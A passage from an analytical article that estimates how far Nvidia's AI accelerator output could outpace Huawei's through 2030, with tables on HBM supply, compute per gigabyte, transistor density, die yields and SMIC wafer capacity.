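The model splits the gap in computing output into two factors: the amount of usable HBM and the computing power each company pairs with each gigabyte.

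| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in HBM shrinks because CXMT and XMC start from almost nothing and because Epoch expects their yields to improve. The gap in computing power per gigabyte grows partly because Huawei plans to give the 960 more memory, which would by itself widen the gap from 2.7 to about 4 times. Nvidia's newer chips account for the rest of the increase.

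Much of Nvidia's gain depends on a guess about the Rubin Ultra, its main accelerator for 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the chip will have 38 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic and 256 GB of memory, giving it 10.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960. Earlier reports gave the Rubin Ultra 1 TB, which would reduce the ratio to 2.7. According to more recent reports, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB because HBM is expensive and scarce. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, it could make about a quarter as many Rubin Ultras from the same memory, and its lead in total computing power would be closer to 30 times than 100.

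So the chips' apparently weak performance partly reflects a choice about how to use scarce memory. Huawei could make the same choice, but it would then need more processor dies from SMIC for each gigabyte of memory.

The rest of the difference comes from transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch expects Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, to stack two layers of even denser logic in 2028. That would put more than 500 million transistors on each square millimetre of the chip's footprint, compared with about 137 million for the Ascend 970.

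Huawei's answer is LogicFolding, which also stacks processor layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and the first Ascend accelerator to use the method, the 990, is due in 2030. Stacking is harder with large dies because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect density where 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of stacks made from two of them. LogicFolding is therefore unlikely to change Huawei's output much before the end of 2030.

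The gap in rated performance between single Nvidia and Huawei chips may be smaller in 2027 than Epoch suggests. Epoch expects Nvidia's best accelerator to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by then, which matches Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS against 2 for the Ascend 950. Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward to early 2027. At 4 petaFLOPS, it would halve that ratio, if Huawei can get the memory to build it in quantity.

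### When could processor dies become the limit?

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month with its most advanced methods by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative and excluded the factories Huawei is building for itself. They wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of this capacity for them. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could make "millions" of dies a month, but this must mean a year. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's large dies, so 20,000 wafers could not yield 2 million even if every die worked.

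The next table shows roughly how many processor wafers the accelerators in the middle cases would need. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², the size Huawei uses in the 950. At the defect density in Epoch's example, 35% of them would work, or 50 per wafer. The 980's silicon area is estimated from its computing power, assuming the transistor density that Epoch expects for the 970.

| Case | Accelerators | Dies of 400 mm² in each | Processor wafers a month |
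|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 middle, 950DT | 1.85 million | 2 | 8,000 |
| 2028 middle, 960 | 1.33 million | 4 | 11,000 |
| 2030 middle, 980 | 2.87 million | about 13 | 80,000 |
| 2030, Epoch AI's optimistic case, 980 | 3–4.5 million | about 13 | 83,000–125,000 |

In 2027 and 2028 the accelerators would need less than a sixth of SMIC's expected capacity. SMIC also has to make phone processors and dies for accelerators without HBM, but it would still have plenty of spare capacity, so a better HBM yield would directly increase the number of accelerators.

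In 2030, however, the middle case would need as many advanced wafers as SMIC was expected to process in 2027. If SMIC kept adding capacity for 20,000 wafers a month each year, it would reach about 140,000 a month by the end of 2030, and Ascends would still need more than half. With a die yield of 60% instead of 35%, the middle case would need about 46,000 wafers a month. Huawei could also get more computing power from each square millimetre through higher clock speeds or better designs, and its own factories may be producing by then.

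The smuggling scenario has the same problem two years earlier, because Huawei could not use all the HBM that smugglers would deliver. Using it in 11 million Ascend 960s in 2028 would require more than 90,000 processor wafers a month and several times the packaging capacity that Chinese companies are known to be building.

Packaging may stop the 980 first. With 13 processor dies and eight stacks, it would need more than seven reticles of silicon, and the largest process that SJ Semiconductor has developed covers six. Huawei would probably have to settle for a smaller chip with less computing power per gigabyte of memory, so memory would remain the limit for longer. If the 2030 supply in the middle case went into 970s instead, it would support 3.8 million accelerators with the combined computing power of 7.6 million H100s, a third less than the same memory would support in 980s.
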